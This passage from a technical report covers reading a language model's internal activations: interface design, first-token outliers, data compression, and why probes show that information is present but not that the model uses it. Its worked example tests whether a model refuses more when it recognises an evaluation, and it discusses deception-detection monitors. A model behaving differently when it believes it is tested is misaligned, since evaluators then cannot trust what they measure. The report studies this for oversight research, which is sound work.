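| Number format | For example, 16-bit floating point | The format and any scaling |

Software for open models already returns some of this data. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, describes a feature of vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, that saves the token IDs and an array of hidden states (positions × layers × width) to a file. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 8,000 tokens at four layers take up 268 MB. This is too large for an ordinary response, so the response gives the file's location.

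*vLLM-lens*, a plugin developed by Alan Cooney, returns activations in the response. It encodes them as text, which increases their size by a third. The same kind of request can also include steering vectors, which change the model's activations, so a provider who wanted to grant only read access would have to block the field for steering vectors.

The interface must return token IDs because a chat template adds tokens around the messages. The last token of a prompt may be a marker that opens the assistant's turn, rather than the user's last word, and a probe fitted on one of these tokens may fail on the other. Template settings can also change the added tokens, and the example request for *vLLM-lens* uses such a setting to switch off the model's reasoning mode.

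The vLLM feature saves activations only for the prompt. To get them for text the model has written, the researcher can add that text to the original prompt and submit both as a second prompt. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so the results should match those from the original run, apart from rounding. The researcher should submit token IDs rather than words, because the tokenizer may split the same words differently. The second run also provides an activation for the last generated token, which the first run generated but did not process.

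Layer numbers follow several conventions. Gemma Scope 2 counts layers from zero, so its layer 30 gives h(31). But according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, that library's list of hidden states can begin with the embeddings, in which case item 30 is h(30). An error of one layer is hard to notice, because a probe may work only slightly worse. In models that don't add position information to the embeddings, researchers can check whether layer 0 means the embeddings by comparing its vectors for two occurrences of the same token in a text. The two vectors are identical in the embeddings and differ once attention has mixed in earlier tokens.

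A layer number doesn't identify a single vector, because activations can be read at several points in each layer. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 95%*, a page of code from an interpretability library, has separate names for the residual stream before a layer, between its two blocks and after it, and for each block's output. DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM* describes a tool that can also capture attention projections and normalised vectors from a running model.

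Normalisation removes a vector's original length. After division by the root mean square, every vector of width 8,192 has a length of about 90.5, so subtracting one layer's activation from the next no longer gives what a layer added. TransformerLens also stores the divisor, one number per position, so the researcher can restore the original length. If the final activation is returned already normalised and the researcher normalises it again, each entry is multiplied by its learned factor twice and the logit lens gives wrong scores.

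Finally, the version should cover the software as well as the weights. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small differences between vLLM's activations and those from Hugging Face's library can cause bugs when developers train another model on the activations.

### Why the first token is unusual

In many models, the activation at the first token is very large and nearly the same for every text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. More than 98% of tokens produced extreme values in a few entries of the activation when they came first, but rarely did so in later positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such activations can be hundreds or thousands of times as large as others.

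The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This pushes its activation towards a direction that an early MLP block strongly amplifies. The resulting extreme values stay in the residual stream until a late layer adds values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the extreme values appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers.

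The first token's activation doesn't depend on the rest of the text, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If the chat template begins every prompt with the same marker, that marker's activation is identical each time, apart from rounding.

The first token's activation can distort an average over a text's tokens. Suppose its norm is 1,000 times that of an ordinary activation. It would then contribute a vector with 10 times the ordinary norm to the average of a 100-token text, and one with the ordinary norm to the average of a 1,000-token text. The averages would differ mainly because of text length, and so would any similarity or anomaly scores based on them.

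Leaving out the first token removes this effect, but full stops and newlines can produce similar activations. Researchers should therefore compare the lengths of activations at all positions before averaging. This check also matters for last-token methods, because many texts end in punctuation.

Extreme values also limit how far a provider can compress the data. Storing each entry in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the storage. But if all entries of an activation share one scale, the largest entry determines the step between the values the format can represent. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the largest value was 3,818. Divided into 127 steps, that gives a step of about 30, so an ordinary entry of 1 or 2 would round to 0.

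These vectors don't affect every method or model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving the first several tokens out of the averages for the Jacobian lens made no meaningful improvement. Sun and colleagues lowered the largest value from 3,818 to 520 by adding a second normalisation to each block, and to 92 with a variant, without making the model worse at predicting text. A closed model with a similar design might have no such vectors.

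### Returning less than full activations

A provider may want to limit the data it returns, to save bandwidth or reveal less about the model. The sizes below are for one layer of a 500-token text.

| Returned data | Size | What still works | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 8.2 MB | All single-layer methods | Comparing layers |
| The average over tokens | 16 KB | Probes on averages, similarity analysis, anomaly detection | Reading single tokens, attention and max pooling |
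| 512 random combinations of entries per token | 512 KB | Similarity analysis, some new probes | Most uses of supplied lenses, SAEs and describers |
| 128 SAE latents per token | 384 KB | Reading descriptions, probes on latents | Finding what the SAE misses |
| One probe score per token | 1 KB | The question the probe answers | All other questions |

Several kinds of probe need only an average over a text's tokens. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), linear probes, SAE probes and probes based on cosine similarity all reduce a text to a single vector before scoring it. Only the attention probe needs the activation at every token. For SAE probes, the provider would have to encode each token's activation and then average the latents, because encoding an averaged activation gives a different result.

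A researcher who can choose the inputs may be able to undo the averaging. If mean(n) is the average over the first n tokens, then

h(n) = n × mean(n) − (n − 1) × mean(n − 1)

If the interface returns only the average activation over a text's tokens, a researcher can still recover the last token's activation by submitting the text with and without that token, multiplying each average by its number of tokens, and subtracting. This fails if the interface adds template tokens after the text, and rounding errors grow with the length of the text. In 16-bit floating point, each average can be off by about 0.05% of its size, so for a 500-token text the error after multiplying can reach about 25% of the average's size. Averaging therefore hides single tokens poorly in short texts and better in long ones.

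Random projection mixes the entries of each activation instead of averaging over tokens. The provider fills a k × d matrix R with random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/k, and returns Rh for each activation h. Each entry of Rh has an expected square of ‖h‖²/k, so the k squares add up to ‖h‖² on average. The same applies to the difference between two activations, so the projection roughly preserves distances.

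If the random numbers in R are Gaussian, the squared distance has a relative standard error of √(2/k). For k = 512, that is 6%, or about 3% for the distance itself. Among the 499,500 distances between 1,000 texts, the worst would be off by roughly 15%. RSA can tolerate such errors because it uses all the distances together. Nearest-neighbour overlap is more sensitive to them, since a 3% error can swap two neighbours at almost the same distance. The provider must use the same R for every request to a model, or the vectors won't be comparable, but it can use a different R for each model.

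Probes lose more from projection than similarity analysis does. Suppose two classes of activations differ by 4 standard deviations along one direction, and the activations vary equally in all 8,192 directions. Projecting them to 512 numbers puts all that variation into a sixteenth as many dimensions, which reduces the separation to about 1 standard deviation and the best possible AUROC from 0.998 to 0.76. The loss is smaller if activations vary along only a few directions.

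A supplied lens or SAE takes 8,192 numbers as input, so it won't work directly on a projected activation. If the provider reveals R, the researcher can estimate the dot product of h with a direction w as (Rw) · (Rh). When w has length 1, the standard error is about ‖h‖/√k. If the activation's entries have a typical size of 1, its length is about 90 and the error is about 4. Across an SAE's 131,072 latents, noise alone would then produce a highest score of about 18, which would hide all but the most active latents.

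Returning latents or probe scores restricts researchers to questions the provider anticipated. Researchers with the SAE's decoder could rebuild an approximate activation from the latents, but they couldn't measure the error unless the provider returned that too. Letting researchers upload their own probe directions would remove the restriction. But scores along 8,192 independent directions would let them calculate the full activation, so a provider who wanted to keep activations private would have to limit the number of directions.

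If bandwidth is the only concern, the analysis can run on the provider's machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe NNsight sessions that keep values on the server between runs, so researchers can train a probe there without transferring the intermediate data. For the hypothetical model, a researcher could fit a probe to 16 GB of activations and download only its 16 KB of weights.

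## What can be concluded when activations cannot be changed?

Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request. The model may refuse because of what the probe detects, or something else in the text may cause both the refusal and the probe's score. Reading activations can show that they contain certain information. It usually takes an intervention to show that the model uses that information, though well-chosen inputs are sometimes enough.

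### Three claims about an activation

| Claim | Example | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | An activation at layer 30 predicts refusals on new texts | Reading |
| The model uses it | Changing that activation changes how often the model refuses | Usually an intervention |
| The model uses it in a stated way | Layer 30 recognises harmful requests, and later layers turn this into a refusal | Several interventions that rule out other explanations |

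In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that an activation can predict refusals without causing them, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both. If changing the activation changes the refusal rate, then the activation affects refusals under the tested conditions. It may still be only one part of the mechanism, and the result may not extend to new jailbreaks. The paper finds that researchers often describe their evidence in language that implies a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

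### Two models that look the same

Suppose models A and B produce identical activations at layer 20, and each activation consists of two numbers. On every prompt tried so far, both numbers are 1 if the prompt looks like a test and 0 otherwise. Model A's later layers produce a refusal when the first number is 1, and model B's do so when the second is 1. The two models have therefore refused the same prompts so far.

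If two models produce the same activations but use them differently, a probe, sparse autoencoder or anomaly score gives the same result for both, because it depends only on the activation. A Jacobian lens could give different results, but only because someone with gradient access had already measured what each number in the activation affects.

Choosing other inputs may help. Perhaps the first number records whether the prompt mentions a test, the second records whether it has a multiple-choice format, and every test so far was multiple-choice. A casually written prompt that mentions a test would then produce (1, 0), and model A would refuse it while model B would not.

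Readings from later layers can help show which number a model uses when the numbers differ but the outputs don't. Suppose a new prompt produces (1, 0.8) in both models. Model A refuses when the first number is above 0.5, and model B refuses when the second is, so both refuse. But if a later layer copies the number the model uses to a third entry, that entry will be 1 in model A and 0.8 in model B.

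Neither approach works if an earlier layer calculates one value and writes it in both places, because the two numbers and the copy in the third entry are then all equal on every possible text. A researcher with write access can overwrite the numbers separately. The table shows the results of doing this on a prompt that originally produced (1, 1). Model C refuses if either number is 1.

| Numbers after overwriting | Model A | Model B | Model C |
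|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| (0, 1) | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| (1, 0) | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| (0, 0) | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Model C shows that interventions can mislead too. Removing either number alone has no effect, although the model uses both.

Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. A researcher with the model's weights could also tell A from B by calculating what each number affects.

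The final activation is an exception. A researcher who has the normalisation factors and the unembedding matrix can calculate, without write access, how any change to it would affect the next token's scores.

If the two numbers are equal on every possible text, models A and B behave identically on every text. The difference between the models matters for explaining or altering them, but not for predicting their answers.

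### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the information is absent. The model may hold it at another position or encode it in a pattern that a linear probe can't separate, such as exclusive-or. The probe may also have been trained on too few examples.

A model's answers can prove that its activations contain information even if every probe fails to find it. The model computes its next token entirely from the activations at any given layer, across all positions so far. If its answers reliably depend on some fact in the prompt, information about that fact must exist somewhere in every layer's activations.

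The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can have the information and still answer wrongly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always chooses the first of two answers, even though the correct one can be identified from the second answer's score. For example, the model might score the two answers 10 and 0 when the first is correct, and 10 and 5 when the second is.

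*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions showing the objects, but replacing those activations changed the models' answers. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the same positions, but replacing the activations had no effect on the answers.

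### Properties a model carries but doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on these models still distinguished past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on models trained with the same amount of mixed-tense data reached 80% to 83%.

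Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. In a simpler test, a model had to compare the first letters of two strings. A probe could still detect whether the letter "c" appeared later in a string, although the researchers had inserted it at random.

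These models were small and predate most of today's transformers, but the problem is general. Training rewards a model for keeping information that helps with its task, and may not penalise it for keeping other information. A probe can therefore show that a property is still present in the activations, but not that the task required it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing properties from the activations of BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They fitted a linear probe with a direction w of length 1, then removed that direction from every activation:

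h′ = h − (w · h) w

They fitted another probe to what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Five years later, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. One of these methods, mean projection, removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

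| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | After random removal | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% | 79% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 12% | 56% | 65% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% | 87% |
| Type of name | 94% | 83% | 93% | – |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | – |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% | – |

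Probes could detect phrase boundaries, but removing that information from the activations did not hurt the model's performance, whereas removing part-of-speech information did. Probe accuracy did not clearly correlate with the loss in performance, although six properties are too few to reveal a correlation unless it is very strong.

These results apply to only one place in the model, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The table also comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

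The later study shows how much the result depends on the removal method. For grammatical relations, the original method had removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, which would harm performance on almost any task. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated this method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With mean projection, targeted removal did less harm than before, but random removal had almost no effect, which is stronger evidence that BERT uses these properties.

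### Does the best detector also control the output?

Researchers can also test a direction by adding it to the activations, which is called steering. A direction that is excellent for detecting a concept can be poor for steering. For example, suppose one number in an activation is a concept plus some noise, and another is only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so it gives both equal weight, although the second has nothing to do with the concept. The mean difference between texts with and without the concept involves only the first number.

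Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these two kinds of direction, and others in between, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the strength of each direction until all had the same effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the best truthfulness probes steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, while the best sentiment probes steered about as well as it did.

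The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases, across both concepts and ten layers in each model. This pattern may not hold for every behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found it for deception and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B, but found the reverse for sycophancy.

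Steering with a detector sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and works. The mean-difference direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers instead of admitting ignorance. A different direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. Adding that direction removed the formatting from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

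One reason for such failures is that a model's output is sensitive to only a few directions at a time. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) used gradients to measure this sensitivity in four models and found that most of it lay in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the model's width. These directions also changed with the text. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection by only about 3%. With only read access, a researcher can't tell whether a probe's direction is one of the sensitive ones.

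A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder latents. They removed latents from the activations and counted how many of the model's true-or-false answers changed.

| Latents removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Important to the probe, and to the output according to gradients | 13–27% |
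| Important to the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Probe scores may still indicate what a model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three directions that predict whether a model will change its answer under pressure. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points, but removing the two that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Three directions are too few to set a threshold, and the perfect score on invented names shows that a high score does not guarantee that the model uses a direction.

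Steering results also need careful interpretation. A failed attempt may have used the wrong strength or layer. A successful one may push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, so a direction's effect under steering may differ from its normal effect.

A researcher who can't alter a closed model might run the intervention on an open one instead. Sadeghi and Becker tested how well directions transfer by fitting linear maps between their three models on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. An intervention on an open model is therefore weaker evidence about a closed one than a successful probe transfer might suggest.

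### What choosing the text can establish

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives a formal reason why experiments on a model's inputs are informative. Everything in the model's run follows from the input, so we can find out what the model would have done with another text by running it on that text. Differences between the two runs are therefore effects of the change in wording, apart from any randomness in sampling.

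The simplest design uses minimal pairs, prompts that differ in only one respect. Bajwa and Poesio paired a system prompt calling the assistant honest with one calling it deceptive. In both, the assistant's reply began with the same unfinished factual statement, and the probe read activations only from those identical tokens, so the wording of the reply can't explain the probe's success. But attention carries information forward from the system prompt, so the probe may detect the word "deceptive" rather than an intention to deceive.

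A counterfactual prompt changes the detail that the researcher suspects caused a behaviour. For example, Anthropic's researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. To randomise wording, the researcher writes many versions of each cue and assigns them to prompts at random, so an odd phrase can't affect one whole group.

Sometimes a third condition is needed to separate two explanations. Anthropic had tested whether Claude models could report that researchers had added a vector to their activations. Altered activations were always unusual in those tests, so a model that reported correctly could have been detecting the alteration itself or just something unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added prompts that pushed a model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as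 alterations too, which suggests that they were detecting anything unusual. The new condition needed only text, although the original test needed write access.

Researchers should also commit to their predictions before seeing any outputs, because a large set of activations offers many ways to find a pattern afterwards. Sadeghi and Becker decided beforehand that an intermediate direction must steer at least 10% better than the mean difference to count as an improvement. The largest gain for truthfulness was 9.6%, so they reported a failure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) likewise drew no conclusion from a steering experiment that had failed a check set in advance.

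### From hypothesis to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model refuses more requests when it recognises a test. A probe for test recognition has a high AUROC, but most of the tests in its training data had a benchmark format. The researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the prompts.** Take 200 borderline requests and write each in four versions, with casual or benchmark formatting and with either a sentence about a test or a neutral sentence of the same length. Choose each sentence at random from 20 wordings.
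2. **Fix the analysis.** Choose the layer, the position and the definition of a refusal.
3. **Fix the predictions.** If the mention of a test matters, it should raise refusals by at least 10 percentage points in both formats. If formatting matters, it should do so without any mention of a test. If the model uses what the probe detects, refusals should rise whenever the probe's score does.
4. **Run all 800 prompts.** Record the probe's score and whether the model refuses.

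The results might look like this:

| Format | Added sentence | Average probe score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Neutral | 0.1 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Casual | About a test | 0.8 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Benchmark | Neutral | 0.7 | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| Benchmark | About a test | 0.9 | 62 of 200 (31%) |

Mentioning a test raised refusals by 20 points in both formats. Suppose that among the casual prompts, 42 requests were refused only with the test sentence and 2 only with the neutral one. The standard error is then √(42 + 2 − 40²/200) / 200 = 3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 26 points, so the first prediction holds.

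Benchmark formatting raised the probe's score by 0.6 but refusals by only 1 point, so the second prediction fails. The third also fails, unless formatting lowers refusals in some other way that happens to cancel the effect.

The researcher could then fit a new probe on pairs in which formatting doesn't predict the label. Suppose that, in both formats, it scores 0.1 with neutral sentences and 0.8 with test sentences, matching the pattern of refusals. This would not be enough to conclude that the model refuses because it recognises a test.

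The main obstacle to inferring causes by changing the text is that this changes many activations at once. Adding "This is a safety evaluation" to a prompt can affect every later position in every layer after the first attention block. The sentence also mentions safety, implies that the user is a researcher and suggests that nobody really needs the answer. Any of these could make the model refuse more often, even if it doesn't use its representation of being tested.

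Testing more versions of the prompt can rule out particular alternative explanations. For example, the user could claim to be a researcher without mentioning a test, ask about safety in an ordinary conversation, or say only "Your answer will be graded". If refusals rose only in the versions that implied a test, the implied test would be a more convincing explanation. But researchers can rule out only the alternatives they have thought of, and they can't separate two properties that occur together in every text.

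Comparing prompts within one condition doesn't solve this. If the requests with the highest probe scores also lead to the most refusals, that may be because the requests themselves differ in how harmful they seem. The experiment supports a causal claim about the sentence but only a weaker claim about the activation.

### Is reliable prediction enough?

Read access may be enough for monitoring. Bajwa and Poesio, following earlier work on high-stakes conversations, evaluate their probes by how well they rank examples. If a probe reliably puts the worst conversations at the top of a reviewer's list, it is useful whether or not the direction it reads affects the model's behaviour. A developer could reasonably deploy such a probe without knowing why it works.

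Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can work without causal evidence, but argue that such evidence helps show when a method will keep working under new conditions. An experiment on very small transformers gives this some support. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports on two-layer models trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could detect how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing this information from the activations had almost no effect. Blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered accuracy by 1 point.

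On longer and more deeply nested sequences, the models still attended almost perfectly to the correct bracket, while the probes for depth became less accurate. So, at least in this task, the signal the models depended on was more reliable under distribution shift. Someone who only wants a monitor can often find a probe's weakness by testing it on new kinds of text, without intervening on the model.

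Explaining or repairing a model, by contrast, requires knowing what caused its behaviour. A developer who mistakes a direction that detects a fault for its cause may remove the direction and leave the fault in place, or make it worse, as steering did with the invented names. An auditor who reports that a model behaved well because it recognised a test is claiming that the model used that recognition. A probe score can justify investigating this claim but can't establish it.
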